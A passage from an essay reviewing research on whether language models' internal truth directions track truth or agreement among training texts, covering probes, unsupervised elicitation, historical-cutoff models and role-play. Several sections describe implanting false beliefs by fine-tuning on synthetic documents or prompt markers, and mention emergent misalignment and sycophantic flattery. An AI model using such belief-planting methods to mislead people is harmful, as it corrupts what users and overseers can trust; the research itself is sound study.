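In this world, "true" means only that an attribute is the one usually paired with its subject. If nearly all the texts paired France with Rome, the same mechanism would put "France, Rome" at the true end of the direction. The program also picks the errors at random, so they don't form a consistent system. If half the texts came from a consistent alternative system, like the Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced Paris with Tokyo, the model could memorise both systems. The hidden bit would then presumably record which system a text belonged to, without marking either as true.

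Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same clustering in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events in them "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it seems, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "certain-false" event but no false statement.

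Ravfogel and colleagues' tests on language models are more convincing. Small models trained on ordinary sentences, paired so that true ones occurred together, went through the same two phases of learning. They also tested Llama 3 8B, an existing model, with questions about what language somebody speaks. The correct answer was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. Moving the model's internal states along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the account, but they also fit the idea that models imitate the kind of writer they seem to be reading. Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as a proof of concept and doubt that large models use exactly the same mechanism.

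### Searching for truth without labels

People supply the labels for a probe, and they can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model two versions of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the internal state for each. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe p that minimises a loss. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, write it as

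$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(1-p(x_i^+)-p(x_i^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

Here N is the number of questions, and x⁺ and x⁻ are the states for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could make that term zero by giving every version a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes this with a loss of 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.

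The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". A probe that reversed every verdict could have the same loss, just as Dawid and Skene's sources could be mostly right or mostly wrong and agree equally often. Researchers usually report whichever end scores better, which requires labels.

Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a model to have the same consistency as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can have it. For example, a probe can use any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If the number is even, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version. If it is odd, the probe does the reverse. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probabilities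 don't depend on which answer is true.

A linear probe can find such a property only if the model's states represent it along a single direction. The number of words, combined with the answer in this way, is unlikely to meet that condition. The opinion of a character in the prompt is much more likely to meet it, and Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that the search often found prominent features like this instead of correct answers. The consensus in the data is another candidate. If most texts support a statement, they don't support its negation, so a probe that followed the consensus perfectly would also have a loss of zero. Consistency under negation therefore can't distinguish truth from agreement.

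The most prominent difference between the two versions is usually the word "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues removed it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and likewise for "No". But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that the next most prominent feature needn't be knowledge. They sort the pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster, which removes other features that separate the clusters.

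### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demand more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Their method looks for a whole set of labels that a pretrained model finds coherent. It gives a labelled set D the score

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions})$$

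where y_i is the label of example x_i and α is a fixed weight. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, each one is easy to predict, whereas random labels are not. Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable, so the second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled true.

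The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels from the search. The table compares the trained model's accuracy, in percent, with that of the same model trained on labels from the dataset, and with that of contrast-consistent search.

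| Task | Labels from the dataset | Labels found by coherence | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. With coherent labels, it was right about 80% of the time, as good as with correct labels. People, who might otherwise have supplied the labels, were right 60% of the time. The correct answers came from the bloggers' profiles, and presumably no text in the corpus discussed who wrote these posts.

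The method only finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance at picking the poem they preferred. The first part of the score also measures coherence, so Russell's objection to coherence theories of truth applies to it. A model trained on the 1890 corpus could probably predict that the claim "the aether exists" is labeled "true" from the labels on the other physics claims.

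Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues made the method's weakness clearer in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They gave models data in which truth competed with another prominent feature, then tested contrast-consistent search and several other label-free methods, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute. They also tested probes trained with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, hoping the probes would work on harder tasks.

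One dataset consisted of statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method produced labels that mostly matched it. When the prompt was about whether the statements were correct, the labels from nearly all of the methods still matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only probes that combined many directions avoided this. In another dataset, the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, but the labels from most methods matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness. Even the probes trained on number comparisons, which involve neither politics nor toxicity, had the same problem in both tests.

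Canavan and colleagues also took pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Changing the tense of a solution instead usually lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points. This suggests that the drop in accuracy depends on how prominent a feature is in the model, which is hard to know in advance without labels to check against.

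The methods also had trouble with political value judgements. When Canavan and colleagues mixed these with maths solutions, the methods scored them almost as confidently as the maths. A high score along such a direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the question has a factual answer.

### When would a truth direction count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be *accurate* about things we would expect the model to know. It should be *coherent*, so that it doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should also be *uniform*, representing belief in the same way across subjects, and the model must *use* it in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence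 is enough on its own, because many internal structures could have either.

**Accuracy.** Probes are close to perfect on simple statements about cities or Spanish words, but less accurate on harder questions. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and used it to screen Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. A probe could achieve these results even if the model's internal state represented only what the people who wrote the labels would say.

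**Coherence.** Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Bao and colleagues attribute this failure to weak models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negations. A probe succeeded if it ranked true negations above false ones more often than chance, which is a lenient standard. The probes failed on every topic for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on five for Llama 3.1 70B and on all six for the version trained to follow instructions.

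The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were almost perfect on plain statements from the fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they mislabelled nearly all the negations, as the first probe in the two-number example did. This error disappeared in the middle layers. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to Qwen3-32B on both plain and negated statements separates true from false perfectly within each group.

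*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) sets a harder test of coherence. It uses probes to estimate the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". It then checks whether the probabilities for each pair of statements could all belong to one consistent set of beliefs. In 12 models, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed, but most failures were small. The median adjustment needed to make the probabilities consistent was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, and 5 to 6 points for the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

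Dies and colleagues also measured how stable each belief was. They used the probe to evaluate the belief together with other statements the model doesn't reject, and calculated how often the model still held the belief. Beliefs about cities held in about 88% of these combinations, and beliefs about medicines in 71%. Different models tended to have the same fragile beliefs, even after they accounted for how probable each belief was by itself. Dies and colleagues caution that the shared statements and probing method could explain this. The models may also have been trained on many of the same texts.

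Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was right on 82% of other TruthfulQA questions but only 54% of questions from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. The number of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each, so the first probe had probably learned features peculiar to TruthfulQA.

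*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) explains such mixed results by proposing that a model contains several truth directions, some general and others specific to one kind of statement. In its experiments, most probes worked well on other subjects but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together also worked on sycophantic lies. Post-training moved the direction for these lies further from the others, which may partly explain why chat models flatter people.

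Wording also affects probe results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that most of the models it tested separated true statements from false ones less well when rewording made the statements harder for the model to predict. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and too small to detect for Gemma 3 4B. Negation made no difference to the probes, but it hurt a method that used the model's probability of answering "true". If probes depend on how familiar a sentence looks, they partly measure plausibility.

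The conversation before a statement can even reverse the statement's position along a truth direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines Gemma 3 27B after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres that some traditions locate in the body. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In a similar conversation about whether the model is conscious, correct and incorrect answers to questions on that subject swapped places along the direction for factual answers. A settled belief shouldn't reverse because the conversation changed, so the direction seems partly to follow the point of view taken in the conversation.

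Marks and Tegmark's experiments show that moving a model's internal state along the truth direction can change which statements the model labels true. Schouten and colleagues showed that the effect can spread from one statement to another. They gave Llama 2 13B premises followed by a conclusion and moved the states of the premises towards "false". The probe's probability that the conclusion was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when the conclusion followed from the premises, and rose when it contradicted them.

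But for many of the probes trained without premises, replacing a premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence changed the probability of the conclusion about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Experiments that shift a model's internal states along a direction show only that the direction *can* affect the output. How much the model relies on it in ordinary use is harder to establish. Probes answer some questions more accurately than the model itself does, which suggests that the model doesn't always rely on the direction.

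The case for calling these states beliefs is therefore fairly good for simple facts in large models and much weaker elsewhere. Uniformity is the least well supported of the four conditions, and we need it most when applying a probe to questions nobody can answer. Even if a model met all four conditions, we still wouldn't know whether its beliefs came from agreement among its training texts.

### Truth, association, plausibility or agreement?

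A truth direction might encode truth itself, the strength of a stored association between words, the plausibility of the text, or agreement with most of the corpus. The table shows the reading we would expect for three sentences under each possibility. The third sentence is given to a model trained on the 1890 corpus.

| Sentence | Truth | Stored association | Plausible text | Agreement with most texts |
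|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | high | high | high | high |
| Paris is not in Japan. | high | low | low | high |
| Light travels through an aether. | low | high | high | high |

The second row is evidence against simple association or plausibility as a complete explanation, because true negations get high readings in the middle layers of large models. Association alone could still explain the readings in small models and early layers, and the effects of unusual wording suggest that plausibility always has some influence. Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism compares a sentence with a stored association, so by itself it explains only the first row. A larger model could extend it by reversing the result of the comparison when the sentence contains "not", which would produce the pattern in the last column.

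I therefore expect a mixture, in which the most general direction roughly encodes what the texts treat as established, with corrections for negation and context.

Bao and colleagues similarly think their own probes capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. The experiments with political leaning and toxicity suggest that a probe may follow neither beliefs nor facts when another feature is more prominent.

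Only the last row separates truth from agreement, and most of these studies use statements like those in the first two rows. The direction could still encode truth. A low score for the aether would be strong evidence that it encodes more than agreement, provided that the corpus contained no later text.

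## Does a model's judgement follow its texts when they agree on something false?

Researchers can't use most statements to test this, because the texts agree on them and are right. To study agreement on something false, researchers have added documents that support a false claim, trained models only on old texts, and asked modern models to speak as people from the past.

### Implanting false claims

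In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers implanted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the whole collection.

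They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility. The table gives an example and the broad results for each.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Did the model use it in related tasks? | Did the model keep to it when challenged? | Could a purpose-built probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. | less often | less often | yes |
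| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air. | usually | usually | yes |
| Event before the model's data ended | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution. | usually | usually | for two claims in five |
| Event after that date | The US dropped its tariff plan of April 2025 before any tariff took effect. | usually | usually | no |

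The tests of whether models used the false claims involved those claims only indirectly. One model, which had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. Some false claims affected answers on fairly distant topics. The false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

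Models trained on thousands of paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim just as well as models trained on more varied documents, but used the claim much less in indirect reasoning.

The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for several turns. In published examples, the model kept making the Kansas claim through all of these challenges, although Kansas voters had kept the protections, with 59% against the change. When asked what was false in an answer stating that the amendment had passed, the model disputed minor details of an abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

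Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning. By contrast, when the researchers put a claim in a persuasive prompt instead of training Llama on it, Llama used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

### Could a probe tell the implants from real knowledge?

The researchers first applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 true and false statements about what categories real things belong to. They counted an implant as successful if the probe labelled the false claim true and the true alternative false. Implants usually passed this test, except for those that most plainly contradicted basic knowledge. But false claims that were only in the prompt also passed, so the probe couldn't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it would soon drop.

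They then built a probe to detect the implanted falsehoods. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false and 20 true claims. They fitted the probe to statements on these 40 topics and 20 others that the documents hadn't covered, leaving out one topic at a time to test it on. The probe detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For the claims it missed, the method found no direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths.

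The probe may detect a claim that the model doesn't treat as false. The researchers found that such a probe responded to features for false statements, but also to features for hypothetical situations and for things that are normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, so the probe may have been responding partly to their style.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

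Before implanting a claim, the researchers gave the model a choice between the false version and the true one. The probability it put on the false version accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in outcome between claims on most tests.

A likely reason is that many other facts depend on a basic fact, while far fewer depend on the result of one vote in Kansas. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, planets could not keep stable orbits, and the model was also trained on many texts about orbits, tides and satellites that the new documents did not change. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

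A model could show this resistance without having a sense of truth, because following agreement among its texts would also produce it. The 40,000 documents agree with one another, but a far larger body of texts agrees on the inverse square law and everything connected with it. Both would influence a model that followed its texts, and a claim that fitted badly with the larger body would be easier to dislodge. If the larger body were wrong, as it was about the aether, the same mechanism would make the error harder to dislodge.

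The model's acceptance of the plausible claims also doesn't show that it follows the majority of all its training texts. It usually began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is at most about a millionth of a typical pretraining corpus. Llama's earlier training data presumably also included true reports of the Kansas vote. The false reports came last and all together, so they may have prevailed because of their timing and concentration rather than their number. For events after its original data ended, the model had no true reports to override, and it often favoured the false version from the start because the true events had been surprising.

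### Documents marked as false

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document. A short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also specified which parts were false. Neither made much difference, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and identified the documents as false, but training on them still changed the models' answers.

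Consensus in the data depends on whether we count documents or sentences. All 40,000 documents carry a notice rejecting the claim, but nearly all their sentences assert it, because the notice fills only a few lines and the rest of the text states the claim as firmly as before. The training penalty applies to every token, and the models' judgement matched what most of the sentences assert. A document that argued against the claim throughout might have a different effect, since its sentences would deny it.

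Training a model to pretend had the opposite result. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations that each began with an instruction. It set out the false story, called it false, and told the model to act as if it were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer endorsed the claim. Including the false story in the instruction can't fully explain this, because the longer notice also summarised the story. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. When they put a similar instruction at the top of documents instead, it weakened the implants but didn't prevent all of them.

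### One sentence in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would accept any claim placed between two markers in its prompt. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen and measured how often its answers acted on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after 10,000.

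During training, the text between the markers had always agreed with the text that followed, so the model had learned to treat whatever appeared there as established fact. A single sentence between the markers then had the same effect as thousands of documents, even though no body of texts agreed on these new claims.

The model invented supporting details and dismissed the true version as outdated, much as models with implanted claims do. Counterarguments changed its answers more easily than theirs, particularly on claims that contradicted basic knowledge and claims about events after its training data ended.

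Sutradhar and Roger also translated the internal states of the model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words came up. A false claim in the prompt raised this reading well above its usual level in the original model, but in the trained model the reading was about as low as for a true claim. The ordinary probes in *Believe It or Not* had labelled claims in a prompt as true even without such training. The two studies used different models and prompts, and their measures may also detect different things.

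Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

They also found that models with a single implanted claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river. These models might therefore accept the implanted claim partly because they accept claims more readily in general. However, the words for falsehood still appeared when the models read false claims other than the one they had learned.

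### Models that have read only old texts

An implanted claim conflicts with other texts the model was trained on. A model trained only on old texts avoids this conflict if its whole corpus shares the error. The table compares three English models of this kind. The last column gives the share of events before each model's cutoff date that the model could both date and describe correctly.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | How it learned to answer questions | Events recalled |
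|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | from answers that modern models wrote | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | from replies built out of old texts | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | partly from feedback by modern AI | 34.5% |

The figures come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. For the second stage of training, they accepted a reply only if its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from an old source passage. A modern model wrote the first thousand questions, but people then checked them for knowledge from after 1913.

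To check the cutoffs, they gave each model descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured its surprise at each:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

The historical models' surprise rose around their cutoff dates, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. Some later knowledge had still leaked into the historical models. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to a catalogue that dates some journals by the year of their first volume. Talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936.

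Old Chinese texts are even harder to date, because the open collections give no year of publication. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with 983 million parameters and an intended cutoff of 1840. For a first version, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule treated the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the name of a sixth-century dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except scattered modern material. When given the reign names up to that of the emperor in 1840, the model continued with the next emperor's reign name.

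Liu then had a modern model date the books from their titles and opening lines, and trained again on 12,262 of them. To test the result, he divided the new model's surprise at court annals compiled in the twentieth century by a modern model's surprise at the same passages. The ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. It began to rise before 1840 because the court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820. A surprise test therefore reflects which sources a model was trained on. It can also miss contamination. A separate search of the corpus found at least four books probably written after 1840 and thousands of modern editorial notes, which the test had not revealed.

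A historical model may still produce an answer when its texts don't cover the subject. Liu asked both versions to complete a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for the train. The contaminated version wrote that this was what people now call a train, while the cleaner version wrote that it was so named because it has the force of fire.

Such tests show roughly what a model was trained on, but not which scientific theories it accepts. Hla, who built GPT-1900, tested this more directly by giving the model the kind of evidence that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. It tended to use classical concepts, though it had some partial successes. But its later training had involved modern models, and Hla himself had doubts about the result.

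Answers written by modern models could carry hints of later physics, which may have contributed to a partial success. Such hints can't explain the preference for classical concepts, since they would push the other way, but a lack of ability could. GPT-1900 correctly answered only 37% of a set of easy school science questions, when guessing among four options would give about 25%.

### Speaking as Darwin

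A modern model's training texts include both the old errors and their corrections. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether taking on a historical character changes what such a model treats as true. They used ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as an Athenian chronicler, as personas. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that people of the time believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that people of the time would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the believed claims is that the aether transmits light. Because all the claims are false, a difference in how the model treats the two sets can't be due to their truth.

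Sturgeon and colleagues put the readings of a truth probe on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here s is the probe's reading for a statement, and the other two terms are its average readings for ordinary false and true statements. The score is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one.

The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each persona's voice. The model then took on the persona's identity in 98% of its replies, but its score for the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. They compared this with two stronger kinds of training. Open Character Training starts with a written account of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer replies that fit that outlook, and then trains the model on descriptions of itself in character. The other method trained the model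 on bad medical advice. Training on harmful material in one narrow area can make a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

| Training | False claims tested | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | the persona's beliefs | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | the persona's beliefs | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
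| Bad medical advice | 13 other categories | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it involves different claims. The rise of 0.28 is for the claims that moved most, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues found that bad advice changed the model more than character training did when both used the same method and number of examples. They suggest that bad advice shifts the model's general outlook, whereas the 300 answers only direct the model to a character it already contains.

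When challenged, the lightly trained model defended 65% of the true claims the persona would have accepted, but only 14% of the persona's mistaken beliefs and 0.5% of the falsehoods the persona would have rejected. It often withdrew a mistaken belief while staying in character.

Open Character Training began to change more than how the model played the persona. The trained model denied modern discoveries 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and its probe scores fell for truths that the persona's era rejected. The effect was clearest in the 70-billion-parameter model and weaker in a smaller one.

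### Belief at right angles to truth

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods that people of an era believed from those they would have rejected. It was right 95% of the time, so the model's states record what people used to believe. The cosine of the angle between this probe's direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Moving a state along one direction therefore hardly changes its reading on the other.

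Before any role-play, the truth probe scored once-believed falsehoods about as low as falsehoods that people had always rejected. This means that the truth direction doesn't reflect whether people have ever agreed on a claim, and that the model distinguishes what Victorians believed from what is true.

The right angle is not very surprising, though, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The era probe was also trained only on false statements, so distinguishing truth from falsehood would not have helped it in training.

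The result also can't show whether the model follows truth or present-day agreement, because modern texts describe the aether as something physicists used to believe in. A model that only followed those texts would learn both the old belief and its rejection, and would have to distinguish them to predict the texts well.

### Would a model of 1890 accept the aether?

The three kinds of experiment differ in which texts agree on the falsehood, and each leaves a different alternative explanation open.

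| Experiment | Texts that agree on the falsehood | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted claims | thousands of documents added late in training | The model usually accepts a plausible claim. | Late, concentrated training may matter more than agreement. |
| Historical models | most of the corpus | GPT-1900 preferred classical physics. | The model may be too weak to reason its way to anything else. |
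| Role-play | old texts, which modern ones correct | The model mostly keeps the modern view internally. | The probe may measure modern agreement instead of truth. |

The implanted claims are the most direct evidence against the idea that a model's judgement follows the truth whatever its texts contain. The false result of the Kansas vote was easier to implant than the false law of gravity, but the two should have been about equally hard if the model's judgement followed the truth. The claims that could not be implanted were those that clashed with the rest of what the model had read.

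In a corpus from 1890, the existence of the aether fits with the other texts, and denying it would contradict them. A model trained on that corpus would therefore probably accept the aether in its answers, its probabilities and its internal states. This prediction is based on the experiments with implanted claims, and it would be weaker if those implants succeeded mainly because they came last in training.

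Researchers could test this by fitting a truth probe to a historical model, using statements that were as undisputed in 1890 as they are now, and then applying it to the claims that light travels through an aether and that one element can turn into another. If the probe scored the first claim high and the second low, the model's judgement would be following its texts. A low score for the first would be evidence against this only if the second scored high, since low scores for both might only mean that the model didn't understand the statements.

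Comparing models with cutoffs of 1900, 1913 and 1930 would make the test more informative, because physicists abandoned the aether over that period. Most of the 1913 corpus dates from the nineteenth century, and a corpus that ran to 1930 would still contain the old books. If a model's judgement follows the number of texts on each side, it should reject the aether only at a later date than physicists did.

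## What besides agreement can correct a model?

Physicists gave up the aether because it was hard to reconcile with their measurements and because Einstein's theory of relativity, introduced in 1905, didn't require it. Most books rejected the aether only later. A model trained on text learns from the books but takes no measurements, so it isn't obvious what could correct it when its texts agree on something false.

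Some philosophers and linguists question whether a model's words are about anything. If they aren't, the model's sentences are neither true nor false, and it has no errors to correct.

### Are a model's words about anything?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't observe the islands, but it learns to predict the messages and tries to pass itself off as one of the two people. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus's messages would have no connection with the things the islanders talk about, because it has seen only the forms of words. They argued that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

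One reply appeals to the history of words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses two cases to show what reference, the link between a word and a thing, depends on. In the first, ants crossing some sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, and he knows nothing else about Peano. The ants' trail isn't about anybody. Luke's message is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, and it can be false only because it is about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and his one belief about him fits Gödel instead, but his word still refers to Peano because its history runs back through the article and earlier speakers to the man himself. A model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history.

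This works only if the model belongs to the community that passes the word on, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that literal meaning requires certain intentions, and that a model can't plausibly have them. Mandelkern and Linzen had already replied to a similar objection that the intention may only need to be very slight, since children use names successfully without a clear idea of any speech community. But they admitted that a model might lack even that.

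Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look at a model's internal states instead of its words. They hold that a state is about uranium only if it carries information about uranium and was kept for that reason by evolution, learning or training. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. The second condition allows a state to be wrong, because it gives the state a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, because it has no such function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training gives some of a model's states this kind of function, because reviewers reward true answers and training keeps the states that help produce them.

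Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding to look for, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why grounding has to be referential, and what a model gains from referential grounding if such grounding isn't evidence of understanding.

Another weakness of the appeal to post-training is that reviewers reward the answers they believe. The history of rewards is therefore at least as consistent with selecting for what reviewers accept as with selecting for what is true. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that the model's states have content, their argument doesn't establish that training selected for truth.

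### Can such a system track only coherence?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that language models can't track truth at all. They call the models "coherence engines", using "coherence" to mean a text's fit with the statistical patterns of the corpus rather than the fit of beliefs with one another.

1. Training rewards likely text, whether it is true or not.
2. The model's internal states therefore record which words go together, and nothing about the world.
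3. Where the texts on a subject run out, the model fills the gap with something plausible. It can't tell this from recalling a fact, because both are just stronger or weaker patterns.
4. Rewarding it for admitting ignorance changes what it writes but doesn't give it this ability. Only an outside system can supply truth.

The first step is right, since the pretraining formula doesn't refer to truth, but the second doesn't follow from it. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Although these models were never given a picture of the board, they form internal records of the position because tracking it is a good way to predict the next move. The records affect which moves the models predict. As Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a board game is an easy case because the list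 of moves completely determines the position. A corpus, by contrast, doesn't determine the amount of lead in tomorrow's water sample.

The third step is also too strong. Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the models' own probabilities did, so internal states can hold some information about which answers are wrong. But none of this evidence shows that a model can identify what is true on a subject where its training texts are consistently mistaken. For that case, Ackermann and Emanuilov's conclusion may well be close to right.

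They also ran an experiment, attaching a language model to a "Licensing Oracle", a store of facts and logical rules that blocks every answer it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, every answer that got through was correct. But this reveals little about the model, because a filter that passes only what an accurate store confirms will never pass a falsehood, whichever model produces the answers. The store also contains what people have put into it, so one compiled from the physics of 1890 would have approved the claim that the aether exists.

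Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position between the two camps. They hold that models get round the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. They count an output as sound if

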